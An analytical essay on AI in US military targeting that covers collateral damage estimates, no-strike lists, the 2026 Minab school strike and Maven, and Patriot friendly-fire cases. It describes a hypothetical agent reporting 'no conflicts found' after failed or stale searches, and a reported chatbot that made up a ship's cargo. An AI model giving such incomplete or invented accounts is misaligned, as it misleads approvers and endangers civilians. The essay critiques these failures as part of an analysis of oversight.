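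Ohlund expects people to move from being "in the loop", where they help create the decision, to being "on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says the computer will then make all the recommendations and do the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", while the human will "just make some final decisions". A person on the loop can still refuse an option but has much less influence over which options are offered.

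People also leave useful options off their shortlists. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a participant in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Software that lists the satellite near the top shows him an option he would otherwise have missed.

Grouping similar options would keep more of those choices in view. The list for the radar could show the best missile attack, the best bombing attack and the best way to jam it, with the variations underneath. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which describes software for planning ground combat, leaves open how best to group results. An officer could also take a few seconds to re-sort the list by expected civilian harm and see whether the first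 choice depends on the ranking rule.

Re-sorting helps less when several tools work in sequence, as in MASH. If the first tool omits jamming from its list of possible actions, the second will not look for a jamming aircraft and the third will not plan a route for one. The officer would have to see the first tool's list to notice that jamming was missing.

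## Collateral damage estimates and no-strike list checks

In the example of the radar beside a village, the officer weighs three expected casualties from a missile against one from a bomb. Those numbers come from a collateral damage estimate. Staff prepare these estimates by measuring distances and applying standard tables. They also check whether the target, or anything near it, is on the no-strike list. Much of this is routine work that an agent could do in seconds.

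The fullest public description of both checks is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon released after a freedom of information request. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed.

### How places get on the list and come off it

Each US regional command keeps a no-strike list. Its staff use a military intelligence database that gives every facility a code for its function, such as 43410 for hospitals. They search for the codes of protected functions to produce a rough first list. Intelligence agencies, military units, allies and civilian departments can then nominate other places, ideally with coordinates, an outline of the site and the number of people there. Analysts check the nominations, and the regional commander approves the list. If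 an unverified place is at risk, the command can add it at once and check it later.

Protected facilities fall into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, the property of aid organisations, and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, food stores and civilian power supplies.

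A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, such as by storing weapons in a school. Hospitals normally get a warning and time to comply first. Only the regional commander or a designated representative can change a listed place's status, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. Staff record the date and reason, add a second function code to the database marking the place as "hostile", and move it to a target list. They can skip the paperwork if troops are taking fire from the place, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike can't wait.

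If a civilian building in military use shows no sign of returning to civilian use within 12 months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise removing its civilian record from the database and leaving only the military one. Analysts should keep the removed entry under review. But if a school reopens there in the fourteenth month and nobody notices, a database search for schools will not find it.

### The five levels of estimate

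The estimate begins with a circle, or a band around the target's outline, within which the weapon could cause unacceptable harm. If an analyst finds no protected object inside, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and considers a more restricted attack.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional US weapon, so the radius is very large | Almost any conventional weapon |
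| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That combination, or in some cases a warhead with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Usually a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target, with civilians sheltering indoors | The same, with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | Some civilians may be hit, so the analyst estimates how many | An attack within the casualty limit |

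People can still get hurt when the estimate is "low." At the first three levels, the radius is set so that a person standing outside it has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Some targets need a Level 5 estimate at any distance, including those that also serve civilians, such as a power station that supplies both an army base and a town.

A strike goes to a higher commander because of its collateral damage estimate only if the result is "high" at Level 5. At Levels 1 to 4, "high" means only that the analyst must continue to the next level. At Level 5, it means that expected civilian casualties exceed a cut-off in the rules of engagement. The strike then goes through a review process for sensitive targets, unless orders have delegated the authority to approve it. A strike with a low estimate can still go to a higher commander for other reasons, for example if its effects could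 cross a border.

According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cut-off number from its doctrine in 2018, so the current trigger may differ. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that such a number, or something like it, forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

### How a function code can change who approves a strike

At Level 5, the analyst multiplies a building's floor area by the fraction affected, the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet, and a casualty factor. The factor is 1 or 0.25, depending partly on how close the building is to the explosion.

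Suppose a two-storey building near the target has 20,000 square feet of floor space, half of it inside the radius, and the casualty factor is 0.25. If the building is a school with ten people per 1,000 square feet during the day, the estimate is 25 casualties. If the database lists it as a warehouse with 0.4 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is one. With a cut-off of ten, the first estimate would send the decision to a higher commander and the second would not. (The densities and the cut-off are invented.)

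Software can do this multiplication perfectly, but it cannot learn from the multiplication whether the warehouse has become a school.

| Question | What software does well | What needs fresh evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What is near the target? | Measures the distance to every recorded building | Finding buildings that nobody recorded |
| What is this building for? | Looks up its function code and the date of the entry | Learning that a clinic moved in last month |
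| How many people are there? | Applies the density table | Noticing that a wedding is under way |
| Which weapon would do less harm? | Compares warheads and fuzes | Deciding whether the gentler option would still achieve the purpose |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Adds up the casualties | Weighing them against the military advantage |

The method also does not account for passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, or ammunition that explodes inside the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against ever presenting a Level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count.

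### The estimate takes the target's identity as given

As the first step in the method, the analyst who makes the estimate should confirm that someone has positively identified the target, and stop if no one has. The analyst is not responsible for making that identification.

Suppose an intelligence analyst mistakes an isolated school with a hundred children inside for a headquarters. No other building lies within the Level 1 radius, so the collateral damage estimate is "low", the lowest risk rating, at the first step. The estimate excludes the children because the method treats the people in a purely military target as lawful targets. Better distance measurements or population tables would not change the result.

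Collateral damage estimates do not measure the risk that a target has been misidentified, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff note is the cause of most collateral damage incidents. An approver who sees a low estimate may still feel reassured about the whole strike.

### What an empty lookup means

A building may still be protected when a no-strike search finds no listed place. Protection comes from a building's use, so a hospital does not lose it by being left off the list.

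Some protected places are missing from the no-strike list because of how staff compile it. The codes required for the basic search leave out homes and apartment blocks, although commands can add them. When intelligence staff cannot catalogue a whole country, they start with the area around known targets. If they have no target list or marked search areas, they work through cities by size, starting with the capital and ending with places of under 20,000 people. A place may also be on the list with the wrong code or inaccurate coordinates.

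The errors may also be connected. Suppose 1,000 proposed targets include 20 schools and clinics that analysts have mistaken for military sites, and the no-strike list contains 90 percent of all schools and clinics. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the lookups should catch 18 of the 20. But suppose analysts made 15 of those mistakes because old database records still describe the buildings as barracks. The search that produces the no-strike list uses the same records, so it misses all 15. The lookups then catch only four or five of the 20. (Outdated intelligence may have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.)

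The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to examine available imagery for protected objects missing from the no-strike list. The imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. An agent that only queries the list therefore hasn't completed the check, because it leaves out the imagery review.

### When an agent writes "no conflicts found"

An agent preparing a target package might query the no-strike list, receive an empty result and write "no conflicts found". It could write the same sentence after searching a three-week-old copy of the list, searching around the wrong coordinates, or receiving a blank from the tool because the database failed to respond, and the approver couldn't tell which had happened.

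A person can make the same mistakes, but a trained analyst who runs the search usually sees the error message or the date on the file, and the approver can phone the analyst with questions. If the agent running the checks also identified the target, it may use the same wrong coordinates in every check.

A fuller entry in the package would let the approver see what is missing. An invented example might look like this:

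| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| No-strike list | Searched at 03:02. Last updated two days ago. No listed place within 600 metres |
| Database of aid organisations' sites | Search failed. No result |
| Imagery | 130 days old. No waiver on record |
| Search of imagery for unlisted places | Not done |
| Present use of the target | Not checked. The "headquarters" entry is four years old |
| Casualty estimate | Low at Level 1, assuming the target is a headquarters |

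Summarizing this table as "No conflicts found" would be badly misleading. As with the drone read-back, ordinary code should fill in the table directly from the search logs. The failures should appear first, since an approver with ninety seconds may not reach the bottom. The software could also keep a package out of the approval queue until someone reruns the failed search or a named officer accepts the risk.

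That rule would delay strikes whenever a database went down, which could happen often in a war. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff already apply the principle behind it. They require analysts to tell the commander about the additional risk if the imagery is more than 90 days old, and about the uncertainties in any technique used to reduce harm.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon has fewer people to look into such warnings than it did two years ago. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved a plan to reduce civilian harm that built on work under his predecessors in the first Trump administration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The plan called for more work before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians are, according to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).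 CIVIC (2024), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, reported that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions by October 2024.

In February 2025 senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already cut staff and ended funding for a shared database on civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Even before the cuts, slow hiring and weak oversight had delayed the programme, and the department completed none of its 11 objectives on time.

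The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands on reducing harm, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) calls this a reduction of about two thirds, although it is closer to four fifths.

*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites Admiral Cooper as saying that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. The team's job was never to review every target, but at the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, one person working ten hours a day would have had less than two minutes for each, compared with almost 18 minutes for a team of ten. Central Command had included analysts who studied civilian life, and a red team, in its targeting process for an earlier operation,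 so this kind of work could affect decisions before a strike.

Rose and Allam (2026) report that Hegseth cut the civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, and that the Pentagon may partly restore it (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).

### What the civilian-harm AI assistant does

While it was losing staff, the centre developed an AI assistant. According to the Department of War, the assistant combines AskSage, an AI platform used across the Army, with the centre's reference material on civilian harm, and helps staff analyse information about civilians during operations. Army headquarters asked for access to improve "targeting and operational decisions", so the assistant's main use would be before strikes. Turse describes its purpose as speeding up assessments, which could instead suggest investigations of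 who was hurt after a strike.

The assistant is a prototype. The centre and a company tested a version connected to Maven in the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, where it let civil affairs staff validate information about civilians in 97 percent less time. The Department of War does not report how often the assistant was wrong, or any use of it in a real operation.

It also does not explain what "validate" involved. Software can quickly confirm that three databases list the same clinic, but all three entries may come from one old source. Finding out whether the clinic is open today takes a recent picture, a phone call or someone on the ground. The setting is another reason for caution, because the centre complains in the same report that military exercises generally lack realistic civilian surroundings.

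The centre also built a map layer in Maven that shows strike planners information about civilians. This could be more useful than a chatbot, because a planner would see a school on the map without having to ask. But the layer can show only what somebody has recorded. Just Security argues that without good data on how civilians live and move, military AI will reinforce existing blind spots.

The loss of the shared database also makes the estimates harder to improve. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the method wherever it predicts too many or too few casualties. Analysts would need to compare its predictions with what happened after each strike, and the database would have helped them keep the records for that comparison.

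### The case for automating the checks

According to SOFX, Christopher Maier, then a senior Pentagon official, said that a large war could involve thousands of strikes in an hour, too many for traditional methods of assessing civilian harm. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Automating more of the lookups and distance checks is probably part of the answer to that concern.

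Staff must check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. Suppose a command has 1,000 targets, its list changes four times a day, and a person needs five minutes per check. Rechecking every target after each change would take 333 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Software could do it in minutes and would check every target equally thoroughly.

Automation could help even more in urgent strikes, when an aircrew or a forward observer may make a quick verbal estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. Software could run the full set of distance checks in the same few seconds.

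Language models could also find sites missing from military databases. An agent could search local-language maps, news reports and school websites for every address on a target list. Few staffs would have time to do this. The agent might find, for example, an advertisement for primary school teachers at an address listed as a barracks.

The safest way to use such findings would be to let an agent add protection but not remove it. An agent could provisionally add the supposed barracks to the no-strike list, but only a commander could clear the building for attack. Current rules already partly follow this approach, since staff can list a place before verifying it but normally need the commander's authority to remove it.

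Too many provisional entries would also cause problems. An enemy could post fake websites that present its bases as schools, and officers who see constant false alarms may start dismissing them. Even without deception, if the agent wrongly flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets and each review took ten minutes, the one person left on Central Command's team would need more than eight hours to clear them.

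## The Minab school strike and the spread of an early error

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles struck a compound in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US databases listed the compound as a military site, but part of it had become a primary school called Shajarah Tayyebeh. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the compound's file before the missiles were launched. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), an account of a Bloomberg investigation.

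The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 23 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Public information about the cause comes mostly from unnamed officials, often at second hand. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

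Counts of the dead differ, and the later ones are mostly lower. In March, Michigan Public reported at least 165 deaths, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) at least 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. A United Nations fact-finding mission later reported 157. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian deaths, lists at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next to it. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had not admitted causing civilian harm but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

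### How the school stayed on a target list

The table draws on Torpey, The Philadelphia Inquirer, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, and TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building and the base in one compound |
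| By 2016 or 2017 | Walls and a separate entrance cut the school off from the base |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in a tool with no link to the official target database |
| Later | Staff review the building several times, but nobody updates the database, which still lists a naval facility |
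| Before the strike | Staff feed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it comes out as a recommended target for day one. Officers at Central Command create coordinates from the outdated data |
| 28 February 2026, about 10:45 | At least two missiles hit the school |

The analyst in 2019 recorded the right information where the people building the strike package never saw it. The officer who approved the strike had the authority to stop it but may have seen only the old entry, in which case neither of them was at a decision point.

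The oversight involving the tool was part of a wider problem. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times put its age at seven years, according to The Decoder, far beyond the 90-day limit in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 rules. If that figure is right, the images date from about 2019, when the walls and football pitch were already there. Someone checking what the building was, and not just where it was, could have recognised the school.

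Haste on the opening day also does not fully explain the error. Bloomberg's sources said that hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for extra confirmations. But the site was fixed and had probably been on a target list for years, so staff had plenty of time to correct its entry but gave it too little attention. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database and had concentrated on missiles. CNN, as relayed by The New Arab, reported that analysts could not update all the information before the war. A very large opening attack presumably includes targets further down the list, whose entries fewer people have checked recently.

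There was good evidence outside the database that the site was a school. The school was on Google Maps and had a website, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes years of public material about it. The commander also had the option of asking intelligence agencies to vet the entry. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab.

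Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, but the mission had alleged recklessness about a known risk, which does not require intent to hit a school.

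### Human error, or too much trust in Maven

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed those who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. According to the article, officials had failed to recognise changes in the images, and analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a human staff, and that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike.

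His sources also described a last review, 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally send the target for closer analysis by computer-vision software, which can compare old and new images in detail. A reviewer therefore needs some reason for doubt before requesting the comparison, but at Minab the comparison was the most likely way to find one.

Bloomberg's September account adds overreliance on the Maven software to the causes. Officials involved in the Pentagon review described it as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence on a target, although it is not clear why. Target-list work that had once taken hours now took minutes.

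A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. That may well be the correct reading of the contracts, but the contracts don't show what an officer at Central Command believed in February.

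In both accounts, people left a false entry in the database. The accounts differ over whether somebody would have checked the entry if staff had not trusted Maven to do it. Bloomberg's account is later and comes from people involved in the review, so it deserves more weight on this point. But its sources are anonymous, and officials facing an inquiry have a motive to blame a supplier, just as Palantir has a motive to blame the data. People had also reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The fairest conclusion for now is that people made the error and that misplaced trust in Maven may have removed one of the last chances to catch it.

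None of this shows that a language model chose the school. The Decoder repeats the disputed claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not link Claude to the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. A recommendation from Maven would not necessarily have come from Claude. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does not establish what that person had been shown.

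### What it means when Maven raises no warning

If users expect a program to warn them about bad records, they will take the absence of a warning as evidence that a record is correct. Suppose 1,000 targets include 10 wrong ones. If the program flags 8 of the 10 and raises no false alarms, 2 of the 992 unflagged targets are wrong, or 0.2 percent. If it was never designed to check, all 10 remain among the 1,000 unflagged targets, or 1 percent. An unflagged target looks the same on the screen in both cases, but in the second it is about five times as likely to be wrong as the user thinks.

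So Palantir could be right that checking the data was not Maven's job, and Central Command could still have had a serious problem with how its staff used Maven. The misunderstanding would have been much less likely if a line beside each target had given the date of the last check and stated that the software had not repeated it.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another account of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some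 anomalies. That is encouraging, but without a count of the errors they missed, outsiders can't tell whether the absence of a warning is more reliable now than it was in February.

Maven still cannot correct the official database, and for good reason. Software that could rewrite records might also delete the record of a real missile depot because somebody had posted a fake school website. But a warning that exists only in Maven has the same weakness as the 2019 note, because another command or program that draws on the official database would still see the site listed as a naval facility. It would be safer to let software attach a warning to the official record without changing the record itself, so that every user sees the warning until an analyst resolves it.

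### Belgrade, 1999

Reviewers had missed a similar error long before Maven existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a House committee that July. Officers had the intended target's street address and tried to work out its location from the numbering of nearby streets, a method he called severely flawed. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases used to check targets did not have its correct location. Staff who looked for protected buildings near the aimpoint therefore found none. Nobody reviewing the target caught either mistake in time.

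In Belgrade, the planners hit the wrong building while aiming for the right organisation, whereas the planners at Minab hit the building they intended but were wrong about its use. In both cases, the checks relied on data that contained the original error or could not reveal it. Belgrade is good evidence that a staff can make this kind of mistake without any AI, which weakens any claim that Maven was necessary for the school strike. It does not show that Maven was harmless, because a staff that already tends to trust its database may trust it even more when software turns the entries into a ranked list.

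### Why multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer

People often estimate the reliability of a long process by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. If people or software get each of eight steps right 97 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds about 78 percent of the time (0.97⁸). The calculation is useful for a process like a supply delivery, where any failed step stops the goods from arriving. It assumes that steps fail independently and that doing each step correctly brings the right result closer.

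The second assumption failed at Minab. After the false entry, staff could measure the coordinates accurately, choose a suitable missile, send the order to the right crew and hit the aimpoint, and still strike the wrong object.

If the first of the same eight steps, the identification, is wrong and the other seven each work 97 percent of the time, the missile hits the school 81 percent of the time. If the military then improves those seven steps to 99 percent through better planning and better missiles, the process's success rate under the usual formula rises from 78 to 90 percent, but the chance of hitting the misidentified school also rises, from 81 to 93 percent.

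Review steps need a different calculation, because their value lies in catching errors that other people have made. The expected number of wrong targets left after three reviews is

N × e × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

Here N is the number of targets, e is the share that is misidentified, and each c is the share of the remaining errors that one reviewer catches. With 1,000 targets and 1 percent misidentified, the three reviewers start with ten errors. The 1 percent is invented, since the Pentagon has published no such rate for the Iran war. If each reviewer uses fresh evidence and catches half of the remaining errors, 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one, is left. If all three reread the same database entry, each c is zero and all ten errors remain.

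| What the three reviewers look at | Wrong targets left out of ten |
|---|---|
| All reread the database entry | 10 |
| One studies a new satellite image, two reread the entry | 5 |
| All study the same new image and miss the same schools | 5 |
| One studies a new image, one searches public websites, one asks somebody who knows the town | About 1 |

The third row reflects the fact that some schools look like barracks from above. If the image gives no clue, a second and third reader will probably miss what the first one missed. The halving in the last row happens only because a school that can't be recognized in one kind of evidence may be obvious in another. At Minab, a person who couldn't identify the school from the satellite picture could have found the website.

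A reader can therefore learn little from three signatures on a target file unless the file also records what each signer examined. All the errors in this example remain after a hundred rereadings, but one review with new evidence removes five of them.

Fresh checks of every target, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours, but a staff could start with the oldest entries. If the 200 oldest contain eight of the ten errors, checking only those would take 33 hours and should catch four errors, compared with five for the whole list. An entry based on seven-year-old pictures would have been among the first checked. The main advantage of checking the oldest entries first is that nobody has to suspect a target beforehand.

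### What agents would change

Language-model agents could be very good at this kind of search. The 2019 note was in one system and the false entry in another, and an agent with read access to both might have compared them in seconds. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will check targets against public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to people. The evidence at Minab was public and plentiful, so an agent told to check the building's current use would have had a good chance of finding the school.

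The wording of that instruction matters because an agent told to "confirm the naval facility" could retrieve the official entry, find the same label in a report copied from that entry, and call the identification confirmed. Using several agents does not help if they all search the same database. One could identify the target, a second could review it and a third could prepare the legal notes, but the approver would receive any error in the database from all three.

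A language model can also introduce a false claim itself. Torpey describes a separate episode, reported in September, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly indicated a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot made up the cargo, whereas the error at Minab was an outdated label on a real building. Once a made-up claim enters an intelligence summary, later readers may struggle to tell it from an old but genuine record.

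There is some evidence that an early mistake also makes later steps less accurate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models do a long but simple task: look up numbers and keep a running total. The researchers supplied the method and all the necessary data, so they could measure whether the models carried out each step correctly. They then altered the record of earlier steps to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the models saw in their own earlier work, the less accurate they became on later steps. Using a larger model did not eliminate this effect.

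The effect largely disappeared in models that reason at length before each answer. Most current agents use such models, so the problem may be smaller than it was in 2025. But careful reasoning does not protect an agent from a false record that looks genuine. An agent that reasoned perfectly from the Minab entry would still have planned an attack on the school, believing it to be a naval facility. The usual formula is therefore wrong about agents for two reasons. An error in one step can make the next step less reliable, and it can also lead to a wrong result even when the next step is carried out correctly.

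In a target file, one such omission could undo the benefit of a fresh check. For example, an officer might ask an agent to compare a database entry with this month's satellite image. The image file is missing, so the agent uses one from 2019, finds buildings where the entry puts them, and writes "imagery consistent with a naval facility". The officer counts this as new evidence and cancels a request for another look. In the earlier calculation, the review would then leave ten wrong targets instead of five. The program that fetches the image could prevent this by marking the comparison complete only after it has opened a file with a recent enough date.

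## The Patriot shootdowns and the loss of awareness among supervisors

Military staff trusted software too much well before they had language models. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after their Patriot air defence software falsely reported enemy missiles. The crews were supposed to check the software's conclusions and overrule the wrong ones. Many targeting staff would have the same job if they used agents.

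John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles because those engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step.

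### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

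The missing reply was weaker confirmation than it must have seemed, because the software had already counted it as a sign of a hostile missile. The software's other evidence was the aircraft's flight profile. Engineers had based the criteria for classifying missiles on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

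The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their training, as the Ministry of Defence summarised it, taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

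US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked information that would have given them a reason to.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

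On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker, detected Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it. Commanders had added a decision point to prevent this kind of accident, but the director did not realise that his order was that decision.

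The official summary differs from Hawley's account and is much shorter. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army about such accidents in 1992 and so has a stake in the argument, but his account at least explains how a launch could follow from an order that nobody meant as permission to fire.

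### What the reviews said about training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Those two shootdowns amounted to about 0.005 percent of the sorties, but 18 percent of the crews' 11 engagements. A crew that knew only how rarely the software mistook an aircraft for a missile would have been far too confident in the software's missile reports.

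The crews had little preparation for such errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's classified inquiry, which criticised training based on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

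The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, training was not much longer and crews still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests whenever events departed from the script.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force responded more drastically by prohibiting Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No more Iraqi missiles came, but if they had, approval would often have arrived too late. Hawley himself accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of missiles, which would overwhelm human operators.

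### Three levels of awareness

The crews lacked what researchers call situation awareness. Hawley gives the usual three-level definition: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. These levels provide a rough way to sort the two shootdowns.

| Level | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The crew saw a missile symbol but not the wider air traffic | Staff saw a track with no missile behind it |
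| Understanding | The crew took the missing reply as a sign of an enemy | The director did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode |
| Projecting | The crew did not foresee that the track might soon look different | The director did not foresee that "ready" would mean "fire" |

People who supervise a task they used to perform tend to lose understanding and skill, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley, a leading researcher on it, distinguishes losing track of the outside situation from losing track of what the automation is doing. Both happened in the shootdown of the F/A-18. An officer reviewing an agent's target file could also lose track of what the agent had done, for example by assuming that it had searched for aid organisations' sites when the search had failed.

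### What happened in experiments

In a 1995 experiment, volunteers made navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work. With automation, they still noticed the facts but understood them less well than people who worked by hand. When the expert system failed, the volunteers with less awareness took longer to decide. Awareness fell less at intermediate levels of automation. The researchers thought it most likely fell because volunteers were receiving answers instead of working them out.

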